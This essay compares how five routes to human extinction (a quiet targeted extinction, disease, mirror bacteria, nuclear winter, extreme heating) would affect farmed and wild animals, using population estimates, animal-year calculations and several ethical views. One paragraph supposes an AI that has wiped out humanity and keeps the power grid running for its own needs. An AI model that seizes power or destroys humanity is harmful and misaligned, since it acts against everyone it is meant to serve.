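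Ventilation is often the most urgent need for animals in closed sheds. A large chicken shed holds tens of thousands of birds and relies on electric fans. If the fans stop in hot weather, the birds can die of overheating within hours. American farmers have deliberately shut off the fans, usually while adding heat, to kill flocks with bird flu.

Most animals that survived the loss of ventilation would die of thirst, typically within days. Starvation takes longer to kill them. Egg producers used to withhold food from hens for up to two weeks to start a new laying cycle, and most of the hens survived.

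Farmed fish in tanks can suffocate within an hour or so after the pumps stop. Those in sea cages would still have oxygen and could live for weeks without food, and some would escape as the nets tore. Laboratory mice usually have enough food and water in their cages for a week or two. Dogs and cats locked indoors might survive a little longer than farm animals if they found water or ate their dead owners.

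Fukushima is a partial test of what happens to farm animals when farmers have to leave in a hurry. The evacuated area held roughly 3,500 cattle, 30,000 pigs and several hundred thousand chickens. Most starved or died of thirst, and the government later had many of the survivors killed. But some pigs escaped and bred with wild boar, as the title of *Mating of escaped domestic pigs with wild boar* suggests.

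Domestic animals already outdoors would have the best chance of surviving. The Chernobyl cameras took 113 photos of feral cattle, and horses, goats, pigs and cats have formed wild populations in many countries. But cattle in dry regions often drink from pumped wells, and fences could keep them from other water once the pumps stopped. Chickens bred for meat grow so heavy that many can barely walk by six weeks of age, so few would live long even if someone had let them out.

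The dogs of Chernobyl show that some pets could survive without their owners. Dogs left behind in 1986 bred, and surveys in 2017 suggested that almost 1,000 dogs lived near the power plant. But Tuech and colleagues also report that many puppies died young, that workers have fed the dogs, and that vets have sterilised and vaccinated them since 2017. Soldiers shot many of the abandoned dogs, and it is unclear how many died soon after the evacuation.

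Domestic species could survive even if nearly every domestic animal died. Suppose a farm has 10,000 caged hens and 100 cattle on pasture, and 1% of the hens and half of the cattle survive. Then 9,950 of the 10,100 animals die, or 98.5%, but the 50 surviving cattle could start a wild herd.

### Reactors, chemical plants and dams

In *The World Without Us*, Weisman imagines the world's nuclear reactors overheating one after another, until they burn or melt. He spoke to engineers for the book but did not calculate how much radiation would escape or how many animals it would kill.

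Engineering studies support the first step. A reactor normally shuts itself down when it loses its connection to the grid, but its fuel continues to give off heat. If a reactor has run for *T* seconds, the heat *P* that it gives off *t* seconds after shutdown, as a share of its full power *P*<sub>0</sub>, is roughly

$$\frac{P}{P_0}\approx 0.062\left[t^{-0.2}-(t+T)^{-0.2}\right].$$

A week after shutdown, a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 7 megawatts, enough to boil away some 270 tonnes of water a day. Backup diesel generators often have about a week's fuel. Once they stop, many reactors would lose cooling and their cores would melt, as three did at Fukushima. Some newer designs can cool themselves for longer without power.

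Used fuel could be a larger source of radiation than the reactors. It spends years cooling in pools of water. Without pumps, the water would boil down to the top of the fuel in days or weeks, and the newest fuel might then catch fire. Older fuel in dry steel and concrete casks needs only natural airflow to stay cool.

The effect on animals is harder to estimate. If about 400 reactors each produced an exclusion zone as large as Chernobyl's, the zones would cover about 1.7 million km², or 1% of the world's land. Many zones would overlap because reactors often stand side by side, but fires in fuel pools could make some much larger. Animals would sicken and die in the most contaminated places, as they did near Chernobyl in 1986. On most of the contaminated land, though, wildlife might still increase once people were gone.

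Chemical plants would also do most of their damage nearby. When floods cut the power to a plant in Crosby, Texas, in 2017, its refrigerators failed, and chemicals that had to stay cold caught fire. Rivers can carry chemicals much farther. In 1986, water used to fight a warehouse fire near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed eels for about 400 km downstream.

Dams would fail more slowly, over years or centuries, as floods ran over the top or debris blocked the spillways. Earth dams erode quickly when water flows over them, while concrete ones may stand for a very long time. When the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine collapsed in 2023, the flood drowned animals downstream, and fish died on the drained reservoir bed. Within about a year, young willows covered much of that bed and gave other animals a habitat.

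An AI that had caused the extinction might prevent some of these accidents. It would need electricity, so it would have reason to maintain the grid and the power stations and dams that supplied it, but no such reason to look after chicken sheds. If the power stayed on, the fans and drinkers in a shed might keep running after the feed ran out, and the birds would starve over weeks instead of dying of heat or thirst within days. A working grid could reduce the harm to wild animals while making the deaths of farmed animals worse.

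### Sudden death and slow sterility

Universal sterility would leave people time to prepare, unlike a sudden killing. Thirty years after the last birth, the youngest person would be 30, and there could still be people to do most jobs. After 60 years, nobody would be younger than 60. People would need to close farms and power stations well before the last people died.

| | Sudden killing | Sterility |
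|---|---|---|
| Caged farm animals | Nearly all die of heat, thirst or hunger | Farmers can stop breeding them, but slaughter continues until they do |
| Pets | Most of those shut indoors die | Most can live out their lives with people |
| Reactors and used fuel | Many lose cooling | Operators can close reactors and move old fuel into dry casks |
| Dams | Fail without maintenance | Engineers can lower or remove dangerous ones |
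| Fishing, hunting and land clearance | Stop at once | Decline over decades |

Japan is a mild example of slow decline. *Projecting population distribution under depopulation conditions in Japan* cites a forecast that Japan's population will fall from 127 million in 2015 to 88 million by 2065, and reports that the decline has spread outwards from rural and remote areas. If sterility also emptied the countryside first, wild animals might get much of it back long before the last people died. The comparison is limited because Japan still has children. People who knew they were the last generation might neglect distant hazards or fight over what was left, and if they fought a nuclear war, the extinction would no longer be quiet.

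Human sterility would spare farmed animals from neglect, but not from slaughter. For example, a farm might hold 20,000 chickens at a time and send seven flocks a year to slaughter. If all people died suddenly, those 20,000 chickens would die of neglect and none would replace them. If the farm instead shrank steadily to nothing over 60 years, it would send about 4.2 million chickens to slaughter.

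Someone who thinks these chickens' lives are worse than no life at all may therefore prefer the sudden extinction, despite the cruel deaths in the shed. But both routes reduce the number slaughtered compared with a future in which people survive and keep eating chicken. Farming, not the extinction, kills the 4.2 million chickens, so strictly speaking they are not collateral harm.

### The killing that would stop

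People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, so the end of farming would soon prevent more deaths than the neglect of abandoned animals had caused. Chickens being raised for meat would have been slaughtered within about six weeks anyway. A sudden extinction would bring their deaths forward by a few weeks and probably make them worse, but no new chicks would replace them.

For wild animals, the result depends more on the kind of animal. Deer, wolves and large fish would gain from the end of hunting and fishing. But people mostly catch larger fish, which eat smaller ones, so without fishing the total number of fish might fall. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* cites work suggesting that fishing may have increased fish populations.

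Insects would no longer face pesticides, but those that eat crops would lose most of their food. Forest animals would regain land, while rats, pigeons and other animals that live on human rubbish would decline once it ran out. Conservation would end along with habitat clearance. In New Zealand, for example, people trap and poison the stoats and rats that eat flightless birds, and some of those bird species might die out without this.

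Ending one cause of death also doesn't mean fewer animals die. If a population is stable, as many animals die each year as are born. Suppose a herd of 1,000 deer produces 300 fawns a year, hunters shoot 200 deer, and another 100 die of natural causes. Without hunters, the herd might grow to 2,000 and, with less food for each deer, produce 400 fawns a year. Once the herd stopped growing, 400 deer would die each year, all from hunger, disease, accidents or predators.

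## A worked comparison of the four routes

### How many animals are alive now

A comparison of tolls starts with the number of animals at risk, and most of those numbers are rough. Governments collect figures on livestock, but researchers estimate wild animal numbers by scaling up from samples.

Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74% of farmed land animals, or 23 billion at any one time, live in factory farms, which implies a total of about 31 billion farmed land animals. There are far more farmed fish and shrimp. The table's figures for them, and for farmed insects, come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that describes its work as "rough-and-ready".

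| Group | Alive at one moment | Range or rival figure |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 31 billion | No range available |
| Farmed fish | 223 billion | 180–265 billion |
| Farmed shrimp | 230 billion | 150–370 billion |
| Farmed insects (black soldier flies and mealworms) | 38 billion | 4–255 billion |
| Wild land mammals | 84 billion | Disputed |
| Wild birds | 50 billion | Up to 428 billion |
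| Wild sea fish over 1 gram | 300 trillion | Perhaps 100–1,000 trillion |
| Land arthropods | 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.5–2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* used 2015 data to estimate that there were 73 to 180 billion living farmed fish. Rethink Priorities used newer slaughter data and allowed for fish that die before harvest, but it had no age or mortality data for 92% of the species, so it gave them all the same typical values.

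To estimate the total for wild mammals, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected population estimates for 392 species and used them to train a model that predicted the rest. Bats make up two-thirds of the individuals, and Scientific American reports the team's count as almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. Over 95% of wild land mammals weigh less than a kilogram. The ten species with the greatest total mass, including white-tailed deer, wild boar and savanna elephants, have only about 140 million members combined. The count leaves out house mice and the two common rat species, which are among the mammals most dependent on people.

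Critics used local population densities instead and estimated a biomass of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, whereas the original study estimated 22 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject the critics' result as unreasonably high.

The range for birds comes mostly from the statistics. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, combined expert counts with sightings by amateur birdwatchers. Their median total is about 50 billion birds, but their mean is about 428 billion. Each species has a small chance of being vastly more common than it appears, and these chances together raise the mean far more than the median. *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions* reworked the same data with models that give a total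 closer to the sum of the species' separate medians, which is also about 50 billion (9,700 species averaging 5.2 million birds).

The figure for wild fish is a derivation and not a census. Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues (2021), in *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, found that before industrial fishing the sea held about a billion tonnes of life in each tenfold range of body mass. If a mass *B* is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over animals weighing between *m* and 10*m*, their number is

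$$n=\frac{0.9\,B}{m\ln 10}.$$

For animals of 1 to 10 grams, this gives about 390 trillion. Some of these are squid or large crustaceans rather than fish, but the deep sea holds additional fish, so 300 trillion fish is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate. Including fish of a tenth of a gram would raise the total about tenfold.

Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, outnumber everything else in the table. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that soils worldwide hold about 10<sup>19</sup> of them, or ten billion billion. More than 95% are mites and springtails, which are tiny soil animals related to insects. Ants number about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Marine arthropods weigh about ten times as much as those on land, but the table omits them, along with reptiles and amphibians, for lack of a good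 head count.

### What share each route might kill

The next table gives a low and a high percentage for each group and route. It assumes that the route kills every human too suddenly for anyone to empty the farms. In the nuclear row, it also assumes that something harmless to animals kills the people who survive the nuclear winter. M marks a figure based on measurements of a real event, S one based on a simulation, and A an assumption.

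| Route | Farmed land animals | Farmed fish, shrimp and insects | Wild mammals | Wild birds | Wild fish | Land arthropods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet targeted extinction | 80–99 A | 50–95 A | 0 M–1 A | 0–1 A | 0–1 A | 0–1 A |
| Ordinary cross-species disease | 80–99 A | 50–95 A | 0 M–50 A | 0–30 A | 0–1 A | 0–1 A |
| Mirror bacteria | 90–100 A | 50–99 A | 50–99 A | 50–99 A | 5–90 A | 0–90 A |
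| Nuclear winter | 90–100 A | 60–99 A | 30–95 A | 30–95 A | 20 S–60 A | 5–60 A |
| Extreme heating | 99–100 A | 80–100 A | 95 A–100 S | 90 A–100 S | 30–95 A | 50–99 A |

Fifty-five of the sixty figures are assumptions, and the other five are not exact matches either. The measured zeros come from Chernobyl, where mammals became more common after people left, and from COVID-19, which spread through billions of people and caused few known deaths among wild mammals. The simulated 20% for fish is a fall in their total weight, not their number. The simulated 100% for heating holds only if all land exceeds the temperature above which no land animal survives in Kaiho's model.

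The low estimate of 80% for farmed land animals assumes that all those in factory farms die and a quarter of the others do. The range for farmed fish and shrimp is wider because those in simple ponds might survive without people, while those in crowded tanks would suffocate.

The low figures for mirror bacteria may look too high because they assume that the bacteria have spread and killed everyone, while many scientists doubt that such bacteria would spread at all. If they did kill everyone, most vulnerable wild mammals would probably have died before the last people.

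### Why extra deaths are a poor measure

The percentages killed are straightforward for elephants, but a mite may live only a few weeks, so every mite alive at the start of a ten-year winter would die before the end anyway. For short-lived animals, "killed" therefore has to mean how far the population falls below its normal size.

Even the number of extra deaths can mislead. The forum post *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* points out that most animals breed and die much faster than people. In a population of a million insects that live for a month on average, 12 million die each year. Suppose a catastrophe kills half the population, which then returns steadily to normal over ten years. The catastrophe causes 500,000 deaths at once, but if the survivors die at the usual rate, about 30 million fewer insects die over the following decade because fewer are alive. Judged by deaths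 alone, the catastrophe would therefore count as a great improvement.

Missing animal-years avoid this absurdity. Suppose that a population of *N* falls by a fraction *f*, stays at its lowest level for *D* years, and then recovers steadily over *T* years. The total shortfall is

$$fN\left(D+\frac{T}{2}\right).$$

If the population halves and starts to recover at once, it loses 0.5*N* × 5, or 2.5*N*, animal-years over a ten-year recovery and 25*N* over a century-long one. The same number of animals die in the catastrophe in both cases.

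### Wild mammals in full

Wild mammals can illustrate the whole calculation. Bats and rodents make up 96% of these 84 billion animals, so the total depends mainly on them and very little on deer, wolves or elephants.

On the quiet route, the high figure of 1% allows for accidents such as reactor fires. For an ordinary disease, the toll is the product of three shares: the share of mammals that belong to susceptible species, the share of those that the disease infects, and the share of infected animals that die. If each is 80%, the toll is 51%, close to the high figure in the table. A toll that high would require killing a great many bats, because a disease that killed every rodent and spared all bats would kill only 30% of wild mammals.

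A nuclear winter would affect bats and rodents through their food. Most bats eat insects or fruit, and those in the tropics can't hibernate through a long cold spell. Rodents could live on stored seeds for a while. The range of 30–95% is wide because little is known about these effects and because the amount of soot that would rise is disputed. Heating severe enough to kill all humans would leave almost no refuge on land, so its range starts at 95%.

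The table below multiplies these percentages by 84 billion and applies the formula, with *D* set to zero.

| Route | Fall in numbers (billion) | Missing animal-years, 10-year recovery (billion) | Missing animal-years, 100-year recovery (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet targeted extinction | 0–0.8 | 0–4 | 0–42 |
| Ordinary cross-species disease | 0–42 | 0–210 | 0–2,100 |
| Mirror bacteria | 42–83 | 210–416 | 2,100–4,158 |
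| Nuclear winter | 25–80 | 126–399 | 1,260–3,990 |
| Extreme heating | 80–84 | 399–420 | 3,990–4,200 |

The routes rank in the same order in all three columns if they share the same recovery time, but recovery times would differ. A disease that killed half of all wild mammals and left a century-long gap would cause the loss of 2,100 billion animal-years, over five times as many as a winter that killed 95% and left a ten-year gap.

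How fast animals breed partly determines how long the gap lasts. Most bats have one pup a year. If a catastrophe cut their number to 5% of normal and it then grew by 10% a year, they would need about 31 years to recover. Rodents cut by the same proportion would need less than three years if their number trebled every year.

Setting *D* to zero understates the harm from slow catastrophes. If a nuclear winter kept mammals at 5% of their normal number for five years, and they then took a century to recover, the shortfall would be 80 billion × 55, or about 4,400 billion animal-years. If extreme heat kept them at 5% for 500 years before a similar recovery, the shortfall would be about 44,000 billion animal-years. If every mammal died, the shortfall would last until something else evolved.

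### What the routes share and where they differ

On every sudden route, most animals in closed sheds, tanks and cages die, which by these figures is about 25 to 31 billion land animals and 245 to 490 billion farmed fish, shrimp and insects. On the quiet route, far more of these captive animals die than wild mammals and birds, but if even 1% of wild fish or land arthropods died, their deaths would outnumber those of the captive animals.

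The loss of the farm population is also permanent on every route, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Individual animals lose little time by dying early. About 10 billion of the farmed land animals are chickens raised for meat, which have roughly three weeks left on average before slaughter. If they all died at once, they would lose about 0.6 billion animal-years in total. Laying hens, dairy cows and breeding animals would each lose more time.

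The differences between routes lie almost entirely with wild animals. The next table adds up the fall in numbers for three sets of animals.

| Route | Farmed land animals, wild mammals and birds (billion) | Wild fish, farmed fish and farmed invertebrates (trillion) | Land arthropods (10<sup>18</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet targeted extinction | 25–32 | 0.2–3.5 | 0–0.1 |
| Ordinary cross-species disease | 25–88 | 0.2–3.5 | 0–0.1 |
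| Mirror bacteria | 95–164 | 15–270 | 0–9 |
| Nuclear winter | 68–158 | 60–180 | 0.5–6 |
| Extreme heating | 155–165 | 90–285 | 5–10 |

For land vertebrates, the quiet route kills fewer animals than nuclear winter, mirror bacteria or extreme heating, even at the least favourable figures. Ordinary disease also kills fewer than extreme heating. But the estimated death tolls for a severe disease and a mild nuclear winter overlap, and whether nuclear winter or mirror bacteria would kill more is unknown.

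### Which assumptions change the ranking

The size of a population doesn't change which route is worst for that population. If there are 428 billion birds rather than 50 billion, every route that kills birds kills about nine times as many, and birds make up a larger share of each total.

The choice of which animals to count has a larger effect on the comparison. If fish are included, farm animals make up a small part of the toll on any route that harms the ocean. Adding land arthropods makes the result depend almost entirely on them, because one per cent of them outnumber the 300 trillion wild fish by more than 300 to one. The guess that the quiet route kills between 0% and 1% of arthropods therefore matters more than all the figures for vertebrates put together.

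*Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* accounts for doubts about small animals with two discounts, one for the probability that a kind of animal can feel anything and one for how much its feelings count compared with a human's. Land arthropods outnumber wild mammals and birds by about 75 million to one, so they would outweigh the two groups together unless each arthropod counted for less than about a 75-millionth of a bird or mammal. Someone may still give arthropods no weight, on the grounds that a mite has too few nerve cells, only a few thousand, to feel pain. Counting insects but leaving out mites and springtails would cut the number of land arthropods counted by more than 95%.

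Including arthropods also makes mirror bacteria the most uncertain route. Few insects might die if their chemical defences worked against the bacteria, but the toll could exceed that of any nuclear winter if those defences failed.

For animals that breed quickly, lasting changes matter more than sudden losses. If a nuclear winter cut land arthropods by 60% and they recovered steadily over two years, the shortfall would be 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> animal-years. A permanent fall of 1% would exceed that after 60 years. Heating is the route most likely to cause a lasting change, because it could alter vegetation for centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues found about 200,000 soil arthropods per square metre in the forests of the far north but only about 1,000 in deserts, so a forest that became a desert might lose over 99% of them.

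Those northern forests would also be very cold in a nuclear winter. But mites and springtails there already live through long frosts, and many eat dead leaves or the fungi that grow on them. That is why the low figure for arthropods in a nuclear winter is only 5%.

### How the animals would die

The fraction of animals killed doesn't measure how bad each death is. A method the Welfare Footprint Institute developed for farm animals could help. For each injury or disease, its researchers estimate how long the pain lasts and divide that time among four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. They report the hours at each level separately, so they don't have to decide in advance how many hours of mild pain equal one hour of agony. The estimates draw on behaviour, physiology and the effects of painkillers, but still involve a good deal of judgement. Applying the method to a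 global catastrophe would add much more guesswork.

The duration is easier to compare than the intensity:

- Starvation, the main cause of death in a nuclear winter, takes days in the smallest warm-blooded animals and months in some large ones. Severe cold can shorten it to a night.
- Infection killed most of the seals with bird flu within a few days of the first signs. Nobody knows how long mirror bacteria would take.
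- Overheating kills within hours once an animal can no longer cool itself. In a heated world, though, many animals would survive the first hot days and starve as the plants died.
- Thirst kills most confined land animals within days, unless a failure of ventilation kills them first.

A quick death can be worse than a slow one. Suppose that one hen overheats over three hours and another starves over 14 days, or 336 hours. Starving is worse unless an hour of overheating is, on average, more than 112 times as bad as an hour of starving. That is possible if overheating is excruciating and much of the starvation is merely uncomfortable.

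The time animals spend dying is tiny compared with the animal-years lost while their population recovers. If 80 billion wild mammals starved over ten days each, they would spend about 2.2 billion animal-years starving. Over a ten-year recovery, about 400 billion animal-years would be lost, over 180 times as many. The pain of dying would therefore matter more than the lost life only if a day of starving were over 180 times as bad as an ordinary day is good. If the population recovered within a year, the threshold would be about 18, so the manner of death matters much more when recovery is quick.

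Most of these animals would eventually have died of hunger, disease or predation, perhaps no less painfully. But when a population loses its food all at once, a larger share of its animals starve in the prime of life, and adults in good condition may take longer to starve than newborns.

### Species and individuals

People who care most about conserving species would rank extreme heating as the worst route, because it lasts long enough to destroy whole habitats. Nuclear winter probably comes next among the routes with any fossil evidence, though the estimate that soot from a major war would eliminate 40–50% of species is weak. Ordinary disease rarely drives a species extinct. Mirror bacteria could rank anywhere.

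This view can differ sharply from one based on the number of animals killed. Callaghan and colleagues estimate that 1,180 bird species have fewer than 5,000 members each. A catastrophe could wipe them all out, 12% of the species in the study, by killing at most 5.9 million birds, or about 0.01% of all birds. Killing half the world's 1.6 billion house sparrows would cause far more deaths but no extinctions. The fate of caged chickens hardly matters to a conservationist, so on this view the quiet route does very little harm.

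### If wild lives are good

Someone who adds up welfare and thinks most wild animals have lives worth living will count each missing animal-year as a loss. The routes then rank by how many animal-years they remove, so the quiet route does the least harm and extreme heating does the most. Recovery time matters greatly, and so does whether insects count.

*Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* draws a stronger conclusion for people who hold this view and also give great weight to the far future. For them, preventing a catastrophe that killed only humans would have almost negligible value compared with preventing one that also killed the animals. Even after leaving out nearly all invertebrates and heavily discounting the rest, the post finds that the human population would have to reach about 1.6 trillion before human welfare outweighed animal welfare. Its author does not hold the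 view but argues that those who do should face this consequence.

Two objections to the calculation leave the order of the routes unchanged, because all humans die on each route. The first is that human lives may contain goods, such as friendship, knowledge or long-term plans, that no number of fish could match. The second is that the calculation assumes people never spread beyond Earth in vast numbers without taking animals along.

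### If wild lives are bad

If most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure, the same way of adding up welfare gives nearly the opposite ranking. Lost animal-years then count as a gain, so a die-off that is larger or lasts longer is less bad. Extreme heating could be the least harmful route and the quiet route the most harmful.

*Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, a blog post, defends the reasoning behind this. Most animals produce far more young than can survive, so the typical life is short and ends painfully. Populations grow until food runs out, so an animal that starves in a catastrophe might otherwise have starved a few weeks later. Killing an animal also prevents any descendants it would have had. The post concludes that a lasting fall in numbers matters much more than the suffering involved in causing it. Comparing 2.2 billion animal-years of dying with a gap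 of 400 billion supports that conclusion, but only if the gap is long and the missing lives would have been bad.

Both conditions are open to doubt. The strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that promotes research on wild animal welfare, admits having little idea whether wild animals' lives are typically good or bad. The director thinks people have been much too quick to settle the question without studying it, and would not press a button that instantly removed all wild animals. Counting deaths is a poor substitute for studying the animals' welfare, because a short life may be mostly comfortable until its last hours, and some newly hatched animals may not feel anything yet.

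The evidence for a lasting gap is also thin. The blog post cites fossil plankton communities that stayed unstable for 1.8 million years after the asteroid, and infers that animal numbers stay low for a very long time after a mass extinction. But instability and low diversity don't necessarily mean fewer animals. The post also acknowledges that the survivors tend to be small and fast-breeding, and that warm places have more insects, both of which could raise the number of animals later. Its link between plant growth and arthropod numbers is based partly on a chatbot's ranking of habitats. If numbers recovered within a few years or ended up higher than before, a bigger kill would bring more painful deaths without the supposed benefit.

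Many people would reject the reasoning even if both conditions held. It treats animals as containers of good and bad experience, and would seem to justify killing any creature whose future looked bleak enough. People also could not undo the killing if they later learned that wild animals' lives were good.

The argument also does not make human extinction desirable. According to the blog post, surviving humans would keep wild populations permanently lower, which is a reason to favour human survival. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* suggests favouring it for a different reason, that only humans could one day make wild lives better. The blog post also assumes that whatever wipes out humanity will probably devastate the environment. That assumption fails on the quiet route, which would make this route especially bad by the post's own reasoning.

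### Priority to the worst suffering

People who think extreme suffering matters far more than anything else will rank the four routes differently depending on whether they consider the whole future or only the animals alive when the catastrophe strikes.

Over the whole future, what matters is the number of terrible deaths, and a smaller population has fewer each year. As with the million insects, a catastrophe could prevent many more bad deaths than it caused. This again favors a large, lasting kill and raises the same objections, but the objection that most wild lives are good on balance is weaker here, because even if that is true, a future with fewer animals contains less agony.

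The result is quite different if we give priority to the animals alive at the time. Nuclear winter looks especially bad because so many animals would starve. Extreme heating might be as bad or worse, depending on how many died in the heat and how many starved afterwards. Animals in closed sheds would be among the worst off on every sudden route. Whether farmers have time to empty the sheds matters more for these animals than which weapon kills the humans.

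### Animal rights

A defender of animal rights, in the usual sense, holds that each animal has a claim not to be harmed for the sake of others. Animals that never come to exist have no such claim, so missing animal-years count for little or nothing, and the routes are ranked by how many animals the catastrophe kills or injures. This again puts the quiet route first and extreme heating last, but for a different reason. The ranking doesn't reverse if wild animals' lives turn out to be bad, because on this view the good of having fewer animals later can't justify killing those alive now.

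Short-lived animals are a problem for this view because it gives a mouse with a month left to live the same claim not to be killed as an elephant with 40 years left, although the mouse loses much less by dying. If the claim extends to mites, their deaths outweigh everything else, as they do in the welfare totals.

Rights also bear on who is responsible. A wild bird that starves in a nuclear winter is a victim of whoever started the war, while a caged hen that dies of thirst is partly a victim of the people who caged her and made her depend on them for water. Universal sterility would give farmers time to meet their obligations to the animals they keep, so it is the version of the quiet route least harmful to farmed animals. Inflicting it would still be a grave wrong to humans.
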